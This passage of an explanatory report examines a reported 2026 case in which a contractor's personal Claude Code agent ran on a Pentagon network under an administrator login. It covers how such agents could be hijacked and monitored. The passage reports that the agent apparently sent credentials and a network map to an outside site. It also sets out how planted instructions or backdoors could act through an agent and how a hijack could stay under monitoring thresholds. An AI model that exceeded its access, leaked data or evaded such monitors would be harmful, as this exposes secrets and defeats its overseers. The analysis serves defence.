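Label checks and fixed release times protect secrets only from leaks through agents that administrators have set up. In the public case most similar to the headquarters example, a contractor reportedly brought an agent onto a Pentagon network through a personal account.

### The agent on a contractor's login

On 29 October 2026, Vittoria Elliott reported in WIRED that a contractor employed by the consulting firm Accenture had connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Elliott cited unnamed sources, who said this happened earlier in the year. Constantin (2026) writes in *A Claude agent ran inside a Pentagon network for two months* that several intelligence agencies use the system, which runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, and holds controlled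 unclassified information (CUI).

According to one source, the contractor gave the agent their login, which had administrative access, so that it could write code and start cloud servers. This bypassed the usual security checks, and the agent saved code into the system on the contractor's behalf. While using the internet for its work, the agent "appears" to have sent the contractor's credentials, some passwords and a map of NIPRNet to a third-party website. It ran for two months before anyone identified it and patched the vulnerability.

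Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) reports that WIRED withheld the website's name to avoid exposing the system further. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had already rated the site high risk because a flaw in it could let hackers inject instructions into a programming agent and steal credentials. A source told WIRED that anyone who had compromised the site might now be able to log in to a secure environment undetected. It was also unclear whether the site still held the data, according to *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), an account of the report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

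Accenture said the allegations were "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", but did not say who had investigated them. It also said it had met its legal and contractual obligations. When pressed by WIRED, the company did not dispute that something that could be called an incident had happened. The Defense Department declined to discuss its networks. Anthropic pointed to its usage policy, which forbids customers from bypassing authentication systems without authorisation.

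Accenture issued a broad denial without identifying any detail as false, so the denial is hard to weigh against the anonymous account. The account's most damaging claim, that the agent sent the data, is also its least certain, since WIRED wrote only that the agent appears to have done so.

### An unclassified network and no reported attacker

NIPRNet is unclassified, and WIRED did not report a hijack or any evidence that hackers had entered Secret or Top Secret systems. The flaw in the website could have allowed a hijack, but the agent may have sent the credentials as a step in its work, without an adversary asking for them. Programming agents often have to give outside services passwords and configuration details, and an agent with an administrator's password in its input could send it to the wrong service.

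The agent had all three abilities in Willison's trifecta, along with the broad access that organisations should never give, according to the Five Eyes guidance. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that people build agents with this combination on government networks when it saves them work, but it doesn't show much about how often attackers exploit them.

The reported case also concerns an agent outside the official programme. The controls on GenAI.mil's agents would not have applied to a personal account, and the department currently bars its staff from using Claude.

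### How an unclassified leak could reach classified networks

Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker who teaches for the cyber security advisory firm IANS, told WIRED that separate pieces of controlled unclassified information can together amount to classified information, a problem known as classification by compilation. His example was the locations of hazardous materials and the weak points of the buildings that store them. Someone who logged in with a stolen administrator account might be able to collect both.

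The other worry is that an intruder could use the leaked login to add a backdoor (a hidden way in) to code being tested on NIPRNet. Developers test some tools there before deploying them on the isolated networks that handle Secret and Top Secret data. If reviewers missed the backdoor, staff would install it on a classified network themselves.

Williams doubted that the government's usual check, static application security testing, would catch this. It scans code for flaws without running it, and a deliberate backdoor may not look like a flaw. It can also miss logic errors in model-generated code. Models write code far faster than people do, so reviewers have more of it to read. 凤凰网 stresses that the experts described a possible risk and that WIRED did not confirm any such backdoor.

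The code is the more serious worry for a classified network, since an air gap does not protect against software that staff bring across on purpose. A backdoor there, like the worm agent.btz, would have difficulty contacting its controller, but it might not need to. If the headquarters agent used a tool with a backdoor, the tool could put planted instructions into its results, and the agent would read them as it reads any other result. This is an inference from how agents use tools, and no public case is known on a classified network.

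### Monitoring built around people

Executive Order 13587, issued in 2011 after Manning's disclosures, required agencies with access to classified networks to set up insider threat programmes, which watch for leaks by trusted people. Their software compares a person's activity with that person's past activity and with that of colleagues in similar jobs. It looks for unusual hours, a jump in the number of files opened, heavy printing, or searches unrelated to the person's work, and some of it records keystrokes and screens. Investigators also consider the person's debts, grievances and foreign contacts.

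Some warning signs used to detect human insiders don't apply to AI agents. An agent has no debts or grievances, it opens files through tool calls without keystrokes, and working through the night is normal for it. In the TechRadar opinion article *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, Findlay Whitelaw argues that agents need their own behavioural baselines.

A baseline is much more sensitive to a hijack if it counts the reports an agent opens per session rather than per day. Suppose the headquarters agent writes 50 summaries a day, each in its own session, and opens an average of 10 older reports for each, with a standard deviation (the typical variation) of 3. Its daily total averages 500, and if the sessions vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of 3 × √50, or about 21. A hijack that adds 12 reports to one session raises the daily total by little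 more than half a standard deviation, which nobody would notice. Within that session, though, 22 reports is four standard deviations above average. Even a count by session would miss planted text that asked for only two extra reports.

False alarms are the other difficulty. GenAI.mil's agents were running about 180,000 sessions a week in April. If attackers hijacked one session in 10,000, there would be 18 hijacks a week. A detector that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary sessions would raise about 1,800 false alarms a week. Investigators would have to check roughly a hundred alarms for each real hijack and might well stop taking the alarms seriously.

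Commercial security teams report faster detection than the two months in the Accenture case. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Trellix survey of 600 security chiefs, in which 95 per cent of companies had seen insider risk from AI agents and detection and response took 15 hours on average. But Trellix sells security products, and the average can't include leaks that nobody detected. Even 15 hours is slow when a hijacked agent can find a secret and send it out within one session.

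A hijacked agent may also finish its work while it leaks data. Oktenli (2026), in *The Pentagon’s A.I. agents could complete mission and still leak secrets*, calls this a blind spot. A headquarters would naturally judge its agent on whether the summaries are accurate and on time, and a hijacked agent can meet both standards.

Decoys avoid some of these problems. Security teams already plant false files that nobody has a reason to open, so that any access is suspicious. The headquarters could add a few invented reports to its archive on subjects unrelated to its work, which an agent that has not been hijacked should almost never open. An alarm would go off whenever one of these reports entered the agent's input or a detail from one appeared in a draft. Decoys would catch an attacker who told the agent to collect everything it could, but probably not one who asked about a real operation.

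### Giving agents their own identities

Detection is even harder when an agent works under a person's name. If WIRED's account is right, the system's records would attribute two months of the agent's activity to the contractor. A monitor comparing that activity with the contractor's past work might have noticed a sudden, large increase in productivity, which isn't normally treated as a security concern.

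Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said at a Defense Intelligence Agency conference in Tampa in August 2026 that the government has no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies (Breaking Defense, *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’*, 2026). It may need a kind of digital birth certificate for each agent, to establish what the agent is and what it is allowed to do.

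The title refers to zero trust, a security approach in which a network repeatedly checks users and devices and gives each as little access as possible. Agents are hard to fit into this approach because organisations want to give them everything they need to work independently. Cossa would start with a common identity system, then set detailed rules on which information each person, device and agent can reach. The office had paid to develop a shared identity service and planned to begin piloting tools in operational settings in the autumn.

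An agent with its own identity could have narrower permissions than its owner and a baseline drawn from its own history. Administrators could also shut it down without locking the owner out. But a hijacked agent would still present a valid certificate.

Certificates would not have stopped the agent in WIRED's report unless the system had also refused to accept a person's login from software. Requiring a smart card at each login would prevent an agent from using a copied password, but an agent running on the contractor's own computer could still work inside a session the contractor had already opened. Administrators would then have to look for signs of automation, such as commands that arrive faster than anyone can type.

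At the same conference Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said that "we need to know we were compromised in minutes and not months". He wants networks that can respond automatically, and expects adversaries to increasingly target human weaknesses such as tiredness and lapses of discipline. A contractor who gives an agent a login to save time would be an example. Bradley proposes enforcing compartments and need-to-know on the data itself, so that one person's mistake exposes less.

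### The records that would let investigators trace a leak

An ordinary file server's log lists the account, the file and the time. That is often enough to investigate a person, because investigators can ask them why they opened the file. Asking an agent is much less useful, because a new session has no memory of the old one, and a model given the old record will only produce a plausible explanation of it.

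The agent's own log therefore has to contain more. The table lists what the headquarters would need to record for each session.

| Entry in the log | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|
| The agent's identity, the model version, the standing instructions and the officer's request | What the agent was supposed to do, and for whom |
| Every document that entered the model's input, with its exact text, markings and origin | Which secrets could have leaked, and which text an outsider could have written |
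| Every tool call, including refused ones, with its inputs and results | What the agent searched for and where it tried to send data |
| Every output, with a list of the people who could open it | What left, and who may now have it |
| Each human approval, with what the approver saw on the screen | Whether a person released the detail, and whether the display hid it |

Suppose officials in the partner country know a ship's sailing date that only a compartmented report contained. Investigators search the releases for the date and find the draft that mentioned it. The session's record shows that the agent had opened the compartmented report and a news article with hidden text. Investigators then look up every other session that opened the article, since it may have hijacked those too. If the agent had hidden the date in its choice of words, searching the releases would find nothing, and investigators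 would have to start from the sessions that opened the compartmented report.

A complete log doesn't prove that the article caused the leak, because the model might have included the date by mistake. Investigators can test this by rerunning the session many times, with and without the article. Suppose the date appears in 9 of 20 drafts written with the article and none of 20 written without it. If the article made no difference, the chance that all nine would fall in the first group would be about 1 in 1,600. The test needs the same version of the model, so an agency that changes vendors, as the Pentagon is doing, should arrange to keep the old model available for investigations.

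Storing the log is fairly easy. If each session's input ran to 200,000 tokens, or about 800,000 characters, 180,000 sessions a week would produce roughly 144 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Protecting the log is harder, because an agent with administrative access may be able to alter records on the machines it administers. The log therefore belongs on a separate system where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them.

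In the Accenture case, the fullest record of what the agent did was probably on the contractor's computer or with Anthropic, since the account was personal, and the government would have had to ask for it. ShadowLeak left a similar gap in employers' records because it sent data from OpenAI's servers.

### The 72-hour reporting duty

According to WIRED's sources, Accenture's staff did not at first take the matter seriously, and the company did not initially report it to the government. WIRED said contractors must report a cyber security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, citing a June 2026 document on the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules. But the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, describes the four documents published on 23 June as proposed rules.

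Defence contractors have a binding reporting deadline of the same length under a standard contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It applies to unclassified systems that handle CUI and that a contractor owns or operates, or that someone else operates for it. Classified systems come under separate security rules. The clause's definition of an incident includes actions over a network that have a "potentially adverse effect" on a system, and unintentional disclosures that may have occurred. A contractor who found that an agent appeared to have sent out passwords would therefore not need to prove that anybody had misused them.

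After an incident, the contractor must identify the affected computers, data and user accounts. It must preserve relevant monitoring data and images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after its report. These provisions predate AI agents, and the clause doesn't mention the text that a model read or produced. A contractor could correctly identify the compromised account but be unable to tell which actions the agent took.

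Another problem is that both periods start only when the owner discovers the leak. An agent can leak for two months, and its owner still reports on time if it does so within three days of finding out. If the owner deletes its logs after 30 days, half the evidence is gone by then. If the headquarters agent leaked a detail in a routine release, probably nobody would discover an incident, so no deadline would begin.

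The June proposal would extend similar duties to contractors for civilian agencies. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) explains that contractors would also have to compile a timeline of user activity and an inventory of the CUI that someone accessed or could have accessed. For an agent with an administrator's login, that inventory might cover the whole system. The proposal drops suspected incidents, which an earlier draft included, so contractors may have more room to argue that a case like Accenture's, where the agent only "appears" to have sent data, needs no report.

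It isn't clear whether the defence clause covered the system in WIRED's report, since that depends on whether a contractor ran it. Accenture might therefore have been within its contracts even if it reported nothing at first. Matt Triner, founder of the IT consultancy Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that an incident like this is "absolutely one that would need to be reported". He added that contractors often suffer for disclosing incidents and may lose government work, while clients press them to deliver faster and more cheaply. These pressures make it tempting to use an unapproved agent and keep quiet about it.

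Outside checks have become weaker. In July the Pentagon suspended a requirement, due to begin in November 2026, for independent assessors to certify contractors that handle CUI. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's memo *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) tells contracting officers to remove the requirement from existing contracts but keeps the underlying security standard, NIST SP 800-171, in force. That standard requires an organisation to be able to trace each user's actions to that user alone. A contractor whose staff lend their logins to agents can't meet it, and for now most contractors assess their own compliance.
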